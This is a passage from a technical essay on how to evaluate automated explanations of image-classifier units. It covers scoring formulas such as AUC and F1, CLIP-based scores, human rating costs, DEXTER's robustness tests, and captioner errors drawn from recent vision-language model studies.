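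Rare patterns explain most of the failures. If a share γ of all images activates a perfect unit, removing half the labels lowers CoSy's form of AUC by γ/(4 − 2γ). When γ is 10%, the drop is 0.026, which is small but enough to pass. When γ is one in 1,000, the drop is 0.00025, which is too small to detect. The overlap falls from 1 to 0.5 in both cases.

These errors are not unusual. Hernandez and colleagues' unit responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, so the description "dog faces" covers only half of what activates it. "Bird perched on a branch" is also too narrow for a feature that responds to branches in general. Ferrando and colleagues' AUROC hardly penalises either mistake, so a high value doesn't mean a description is complete.

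A label can have a nearly perfect AUC without accounting for much of what the unit does. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Zaigrajew and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.97 for LINE's labels, but an average correlation of only 0.08 between a unit's activations and SigLIP's measure of how well the label fits each photograph. Some of the gap is probably due to SigLIP's errors. The choice of formula also changes which method appears best. On the same type of network trained to recognise places, LINE had a higher AUC than the method that did better on correlation (0.94 against 0.84).

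Replacing AUC with overlap in CoSy wouldn't solve the problem, because CoSy treats real photographs of dogs as if they didn't fit "dog", and the overlap would be low even for the correct description. AUC and MAD are relatively insensitive to such missing labels, so they suit generated pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using another model to score how well the description fits every image, real and generated, so that the labels are complete.

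Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations changes its score. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also tested how reliably each formula ranks correct descriptions above wrong ones on units whose concept is known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by CoSy's AUC at 0.76, MAD at 0.70 and recall at 0.67. Most of these units were class outputs, with the class name as the correct answer.

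SAIA's predictiveness score is closely related to inverse balanced accuracy, which fails the Missing Labels test. How much this matters depends on what a language model chooses to show in the ten pictures that should score low. Suppose the dog unit is wrongly described as "poodle". If those ten pictures show cats and chairs, all 20 predictions are correct and the score is 100%. If they show other breeds of dog, the unit responds to all 20 pictures and the score is 50%.

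### Similarity scores

Some evaluations compare a description with existing data instead of new pictures. The one that requires the least compute uses CLIP to measure how well the text fits the images that activate the unit most. Ferrando and colleagues took the five images that most activated the feature in a separate test set, masked everything outside the active regions, and averaged the cosine similarity between the description and each image.

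The resulting CLIP scores hardly differ, even where the methods clearly differed in AUROC. For the middle layer of Gemma 3, the average was 0.186 for descriptions from steering, 0.190 for those from masked top images, and 0.193 for those from both. For InternVL3, the score was 0.199 both for descriptions from top images alone and for those from the combination. Such small differences can be statistically significant over thousands of features, but they are not much use for judging any single description.

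The CLIP score also uses the network only to choose images and regions. A description that fits the top images will score well even if a thousand other images fit it equally well but don't activate the unit. The score resembles recall in this respect, and CLIP's own errors also affect it.

Carnemolla and colleagues used a different CLIP-based score, CLIP-IQA, to compare DEXTER's pictures with DiffExplainer's. DEXTER scored 0.94 and DiffExplainer 0.89, which they interpret as better semantic alignment. But CLIP-IQA was designed to assess the look and feel of images, and its calculation doesn't involve the target classifier, so a blurry picture of the right texture could easily score lower than a sharp picture of the wrong object.

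Comparing regions is more informative for finding which part of an image matters. Ferrando and colleagues used a segmentation model to outline whatever the description named in the images that activate the feature most strongly, then measured how much the outline overlapped the region where the feature was active. "Bird" and "branch" may fit a whole photograph equally well, but their outlines differ, so this score can show that a description names the bird when the feature responds to the branch. It doesn't work for properties without an outline, such as blur, and like the CLIP score, it covers only strongly activating images.

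Researchers also compare descriptions with human-written ones, as in the evaluation of MILAN. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this assumes each unit has a single correct description. A unit that responds to several unrelated things, or to a graphical pattern with no name, may not have one.

### Language models as judges

When the right answer is known, a language model can judge which of two descriptions is closer to it. GPT-4 did this ten times for each pair of descriptions of SAIA's planted dependencies. This requires only comparing meanings, which language models do well. Without a right answer, a judge that receives only the text can assess whether a report is clear and sounds plausible, as in the FairFace ratings, but it has no evidence about the classifier.

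A language model can help score an explanation by simulating the unit. It receives the explanation and predicts how strongly the unit will respond to each of a set of inputs. Researchers then compare these predictions with the unit's real activations, so the score depends on how the network behaves.

Chiaburu and colleagues used the same language model, a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, to write the explanations and to simulate the activations. To write an explanation, the model received captions of small image patches, each with the unit's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. For one unit, these included a close-up of grass with an activation of 5 and a patch of cloudy sky with an activation of 6. The unit may respond to both, or it may respond to something the captions leave out, such as a soft texture, in which case the explanation can't mention it. Using the same model in both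 roles could inflate the score, because the model may predict activations correctly from its own vague phrases when a human reader would not.

The score also depends on which inputs are used. Simulating responses to a whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so language-model researchers often use a sample in which half the inputs activate the unit strongly and the other half are random. If the description "animal" were tested on the dog unit with 25 dogs and 25 random images, only about five of the images would show animals other than dogs, so the description would be right for about 45 of the 50. Yet in the full collection, two thirds of the animals leave the unit inactive. Correlation passes both sanity checks on a fair sample, but with this kind of sampling it fails the Extra Labels test and narrowly fails the other.

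### Human ratings

The most common human evaluation shows people a unit's top images and asks whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. "Animal" would get full marks for the dog unit, because all its top images show animals. Kopf and colleagues make the related criticism that the top images represent only the extreme end of a unit's behaviour.

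In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation*, Oikarinen and colleagues had people judge descriptions against images from the whole range of activations, then correlated their judgments with the activations. Cost is the obstacle, since having three Mechanical Turk workers check one description against every image in the dataset would cost about $600, and the full study would have cost $108,000.

Choosing the images at random is inefficient, because most descriptions fit very few images and a small sample may contain none of them. The researchers therefore used SigLIP to estimate how well the description fits each image. They combined this estimate with the unit's activation to find the images likely to contribute most to the correlation, and sampled those more often. To avoid biasing the result, they weighted each sampled image by p/q, where p is its probability of being chosen under random sampling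 and q is its actual probability. An image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling therefore counts one tenth as much. This method matched the accuracy of random sampling with about a thirtieth of the images.

The other difficulty is that raters make mistakes. In a trial with simple concepts such as "lizard", workers gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. If a concept appears in ten of 1,000 images, a worker with that error rate who checks them all will correctly mark about nine and wrongly mark about 129 of the other 990. More than nine in ten of the marked images then won't contain the concept.

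A majority vote helps, but it ignores how rare the concept is, so the researchers used Bayes' rule instead. If the concept appears in 1% of images, the odds before any rating are 1 to 99. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7. The probability that the concept is present is only 6% after one "yes", 31% after two, and 75% after three, whereas a majority vote would simply count the concept as present. Using Bayes' rule reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. Together, the two changes cut the study's cost to $720, or about $4 per description.

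The saving depends partly on how accurately SigLIP matches images to descriptions. If it wrongly gives low scores to a certain kind of image that fits the description, the sample will contain few such images, and those few will carry large weights. The estimate is still correct on average, but one of these images can shift it a lot.

### Combining two incomplete tests

Ratings of top images and tests on generated pictures have opposite weaknesses. Ratings of top images measure recall and miss descriptions that are too broad. Generated pictures can measure precision, which misses descriptions that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues propose combining the two into an F1-score:

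F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the dog unit, assuming that the generator draws animals and breeds in the same proportions as the collection, the result is as follows.

| Description | Precision, from generated pictures | Recall, from activating images | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Poodle | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Both parts are cheap, and the combination puts the correct description clearly first.

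The F1 score can still fail for patterns that always appear together. Suppose the "dog sled" output responds only to snow, but every photograph that activates it strongly also shows a sled. The description "sled" then has perfect recall. If the image generator also draws snow under every sled, precision is perfect too, and "sled" gets an F1 of 1. A different formula wouldn't help, because "sled" and "snow" make the same prediction for every picture in the test. Telling them apart requires a picture of one without the other, such as a sled on grass.

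## Where do errors enter between the classifier and the sentence?

Suppose a classifier's "dog sled" output responds to dogs and to the coarse grain of wind-blown snow, but not to sleds. A correct explanation would mention the dogs and the grain and leave out the sled. To produce it, DEXTER's search has to find words for both patterns, and the diffusion model has to draw them. Then a captioner has to describe what is in the pictures, and a language model has to write a report without adding anything. Any of these steps can replace the grain with something more familiar, and the finished report doesn't show which step did so.

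### What an optimised image leaves out

Errors can arise before any words are involved, because a network may process photographs differently from images made to raise a score. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. They generated images for its class outputs with an older method that doesn't use a diffusion model. In each layer, they compared the activations for these images with those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as two photographs of different classes.

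The similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, where an image generated for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza are. It rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images don't explain how a network processes photographs. That may be too strong, because two photographs of dog sleds share a lot that may not affect the classifier's output, such as sky and trees. An image that isolated the decisive pattern would therefore also score below 1. But a value near 0 in layers that respond to parts of objects is hard to explain this way.

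They also proved that even a perfect search has limits. Someone who knows a function's highest and lowest values, and the inputs that produce them, still knows little about how the function behaves in between. Suppose the "dog sled" score is a weighted sum of snow and dogs, each measured from 0 to 1.

| Picture | Weights 0.9 for snow, 0.1 for dogs | Weights 0.1 for snow, 0.9 for dogs |
|---|---|---|
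| Snow and dogs | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Snow only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dogs only | 0.1 | 0.9 |

One classifier relies almost entirely on snow and the other on dogs, but for both, the search returns a picture of dogs on snow with a score of 1. That picture can't show which pattern each classifier relies on, even if it comes from a diffusion model. The remedy is to score pictures that contain only one of the patterns.

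The proof is about guarantees that hold for every possible network, so optimised images may still be informative about a particular one. Geirhos and colleagues call them useful, but recommend them only for generating hypotheses, not confirming them, and only alongside other evidence such as photographs. People who control a network can also alter it so that its optimised images mislead while its accuracy barely changes.

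DEXTER's pictures look much more like photographs than the images in this study, so they may do better on the layer-by-layer comparison. An auditor can run that comparison on any network, but needs photographs of the class, which a data-free audit doesn't have.

### DEXTER's robustness tests

The search itself can also go wrong, for instance by settling on a poor word early. Carnemolla and colleagues tested this by planting a false starting word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", for each of the 30 classes in their comparison of prompts. The finished prompts, scored in the same way, averaged 76.8% with the false start and 75.4% without it.

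They also recorded the words the search adopted along the way. In a run for "patio" with an ordinary random start, the search moved from "head" and "book" through "window" and "house" to "courtyard", "terrace" and "patio".

The search can therefore recover from a bad start, although "lion" is an easy mistake to correct. A tiger classifier gives pictures of lions a low score, so almost any better word will replace it. If the loss attached to "lion" also starts at infinity, as DEXTER's losses normally do, the first word tried will replace it. A harder test would plant a word whose pictures receive a moderate score, such as "husky" for "dog sled".

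The result does not rule out biases from BERT or Stable Diffusion, though Carnemolla and colleagues interpret it more broadly, as evidence that DEXTER's output reflects the classifier and not those biases. BERT and Stable Diffusion were the same in both conditions. If Stable Diffusion always draws smooth snow, it does so whether the search starts from "lion" or from a random word, and the two averages will agree.

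A second test used the finished prompts for eight classes to generate three new sets of 100 pictures from each. The scores hardly changed. For "volleyball", the least stable class, the average was 55.3% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. But percentages based on 100 pictures are fairly stable even when the individual pictures differ a lot. If each picture had an independent 55% chance of success, the standard deviation would be about 5 points.

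This test also leaves the prompt fixed, so it doesn't show whether a new search would find the same words. To check that, an auditor should repeat the whole search from different starting words and compare the final prompts, since two prompts can score equally well but describe different patterns.

### Patterns that the generator or the vocabulary can't supply

Neither robustness test shows that the diffusion model can draw everything the classifier uses. With only four denoising steps, it may lose fine textures such as the grain of snow. If it can't draw the grain, no prompt can raise the score by adding it, and the search will return something else that raises the score, such as huskies.

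A safety filter may also remove pictures that the generator can draw. Carnemolla and colleagues use Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker, which discards pictures it classes as inappropriate. Their test classes include "miniskirt" and "bathing cap". If the classifier's output for one of these classes responds to bare skin, the checker might remove some of the most informative pictures before anyone describes them. Recording how many pictures the checker discards, and how the classifier scores them, would show whether this happens.

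To test patterns that the generator can't draw, an auditor could photograph coarse snow close up, or use a program to produce grain of different sizes, and run the images through the classifier. If they raise the score more than DEXTER's best pictures do, the generator or the search has missed something. Researchers could also deliberately train a classifier to depend on a fine texture and see what DEXTER reports. The gender bias planted in the FairFace experiment was an easier target because it is easy to name and draw.

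The vocabulary causes a similar loss. DEXTER's vocabulary rarely has a single word for a particular spacing of lines or an irregular curve, though a longer description could capture either. A soft prompt isn't limited to words, so it can be used to measure the loss. If pictures from the best soft prompt score much higher than pictures from the best words, the words have probably left something out.

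### How much can a description carry?

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how well language can describe visual patterns. It describes 438 neurons in monkeys' V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area. V1 neurons respond mainly to simple patterns, such as edges at a certain angle or lines with a certain spacing. V4 neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture.

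These are brain cells, not units of a classifier. The researchers predicted each cell's response to the new pictures with network models trained on earlier recordings, rather than showing the pictures to animals. They kept only the cells that these models predicted well, which was about half of them for V4. Each V4 model does use a classifier, since it predicts a cell's response from the features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

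For each neuron, a model ranked 1.2 million ImageNet photographs by predicted response. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google vision-language model, had captioned the photographs in detail. Gemini used the captions of the top 15 to describe what activates the neuron. For neurons that also respond to ordinary pictures, it used the captions of the bottom 15 to describe what suppresses them. An image generator drew new pictures from each description. Because words specify position and angle poorly, the researchers rotated, shifted and resized each picture to get the most extreme predicted response. They did the same to random photographs for comparison.

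The table gives the percentage of neurons whose response to the best picture was in the highest or lowest 5% of responses to photographs.

| Area and target | Pictures from descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, highest 5% | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4, lowest 5% | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V1, highest 5% | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1, lowest 5% | 56.6 | 23.5 |

Descriptions clearly carry a lot of information, even about V1's simple patterns, but the rotations helped. A description can specify "fine parallel lines" without giving their exact angle, which the search for the best rotation supplies.

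The target is also broad. Each description came from the top 15 photographs, but the highest 5% of 1.2 million is 60,000, so a fairly vague description can pass. Another result suggests that the descriptions of V1 neurons lose more detail than the table shows. Lad and colleagues measured how similar the neurons were, based on responses to their top photographs, and repeated this with the pictures drawn from the descriptions. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.49 in V4 but only 0.25 in V1, even though both areas reached 96.1% in the main test.

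Suppression in V1 was the hardest to describe. One possible reason is that many different patterns suppress a V1 neuron, so a single description covers only some of them. Or language, or the models that process it, may not be able to specify angles and line spacing precisely enough. Lad and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation is right.

It would make sense to report a pattern like this with a picture and a measurement as well as a sentence. One can measure the effect of fine detail without naming it by gradually blurring the snow, keeping the dogs sharp, and recording the "dog sled" logit. If the logit falls as soon as the grain disappears, while the ground is still white, "snow" is too broad a description. Blurring the sky by the same amount would show how much of the drop comes from blurring in general.

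### Captions that describe what is usual

Suppose DEXTER generates the right image for our classifier, with dogs in harness on grainy snow and no sled. The captioner may still write that huskies are pulling a sled, because dogs in harness usually are.

Recent vision-language models make this kind of mistake often. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models chose the right number for 91.6% of the ordinary pictures but only 49.5% of the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual number 77% of the time, so most errors weren't random miscounts.

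When an edit removed something, such as one of an animal's four legs, the models still gave the usual number about two thirds of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when an edit added something. This is worrying for explanations of classifiers, because the most important fact about a picture may be that the object named by the class isn't in it.

Hiding the class name from the captioner probably won't solve this. DEXTER's captioner already works without the name. In *CounterCount*, replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models seem to recognise the subject in the picture and then answer from what they learned about it. Warning them that some pictures were altered raised accuracy on the altered ones by only 4.3 points.

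However, the information is often available to the model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave models 16 worked examples before each question, some of them with unusual pictures. The questions covered number, colour, shape, direction and position. For the largest model, accuracy rose by 27.2 points on pictures that contradict expectations and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. A model that couldn't detect the evidence wouldn't have improved this much. On counting questions, though, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 6.3 points. A captioner might likewise improve if its instructions included examples of pictures with an expected object missing.

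These studies asked specific questions, but a captioner chooses what to mention, so it can also err by leaving things out. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) found that people rarely mention counts, positions or absences when they describe pictures. They estimate that only about 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a large collection of pictures and text from the web, describe the picture by saying that something is absent or not the case. Models trained on such captions handled counts, positions and absences poorly, and making the models or the training set larger didn't solve the problem. Annotators did provide this information when explicitly asked for it.

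DEXTER instructs its captioner to include only what is visible, which discourages captions such as "there is no sled". An auditor could instead prompt the captioner to list things that are expected in the scene but not visible.

The words already in a caption can also mislead the model. *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied detailed captions by LLaVA-1.5, an older model. After roughly the first fifth of a caption, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture rose about tenfold, and the picture had much less influence on the choice of the next word. This risk is lower for DEXTER's one-sentence captions than for the long captions in the monkey study.

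As a check, Liu and colleagues asked the model to describe any element of the picture in one word or phrase, so it had no earlier text to rely on. Using the probability it then gave each object, they could distinguish real objects from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 using the probability from the original caption. This may not help with the sled if the dogs and harnesses in the picture are enough to suggest one.

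Another option is to ask separate questions about each part of a caption. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, had models fill in a missing word, as in "Some women are playing … on the beach". In the picture, the women play soccer and some men play volleyball, but a model may answer "volleyball" because it fits the sentence. They then asked the models directly about what the picture showed. When the small model Gemma 3 4B had stuck to the wrong word suggested by the text, it still recognised the correct thing in the picture 92.9% of the time. But it rejected false statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball, only 16.1% of the time.

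An auditor who asks "Is there a sled?" should therefore also ask about things that would fit the scene but are definitely absent, such as a snowmobile. If the model's answer to those questions is also yes, its answer about the sled is weak evidence that the sled is there. Fang and colleagues found the bias harder to observe in stronger models when the conflict between text and picture was simple. Yet Claude Sonnet 5 was right for only 47.5% of the altered pictures in *CounterCount*, so using a newer captioner isn't a sufficient safeguard.

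The most direct check is to edit the picture. If the caption mentions a sled, an auditor can compare captions for two versions, one with a clearly visible sled and one without. If both captions mention a sled, the mention doesn't depend on whether the picture contains one. The monkey study used a weaker check, in which an image generator drew a new picture from each caption. The new pictures resembled the originals more than they resembled random photographs. This check can miss an invented sled, because a generated picture of dogs with a sled would still resemble the original picture of dogs more than it resembled random photographs.

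### What the language model already knows about the class

Even if all 50 captions are accurate, the language model that writes the report can add the sled on its own, because it receives the class name and has learned what a dog sled is. Carnemolla and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to a low value to limit invented statements. This reduces random slips but does little against common associations, because the model assigns them high probability. The model can also add explanations, as in the report that attributed youthful faces to social standards.

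Withholding the class name, as GIFT does, is more likely to help with the language model than with the captioner, because the language model never receives the pictures. An auditor can test the language model with a false name, for example by giving it captions for "ski" under the heading "dog sled". If the report mentions harnesses and none of the captions do, the language model added them because of the name. Requiring it to list the captions behind each statement would make such additions easier to find in ordinary reports.

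### When the models share the same expectations

Carnemolla and colleagues found in their cue test that phrases from the reports usually raised the classifier's score, and they argue this shows that the whole process avoids passing on biases and invented details. But a sled invented in a report could pass this test, because the diffusion model would probably draw dogs and snow along with it.

Lad and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. The photographs for the descriptions came from ImageNet, and the captioner, the image generator and the models of V4 neurons all learned from similar pictures. Every model can easily handle patterns that are common in ImageNet, so the models may agree for reasons unrelated to the neuron. The random photographs show that this can't explain the whole result, but the descriptions might still fail on other kinds of pictures. Lad and colleagues suggest repeating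 the test with scientific images and artistic renderings.

Replacing one component at a time can show where an error entered. For the "dog sled" report, a person could caption the same 50 pictures and give those captions to the same language model. If the sled disappears from the report, the captioner probably added it. If the sled remains although no caption mentions it, the language model added it. If the person also sees a sled in most of the pictures, an auditor can test whether the logit depends on it by editing it out and measuring the logit again.
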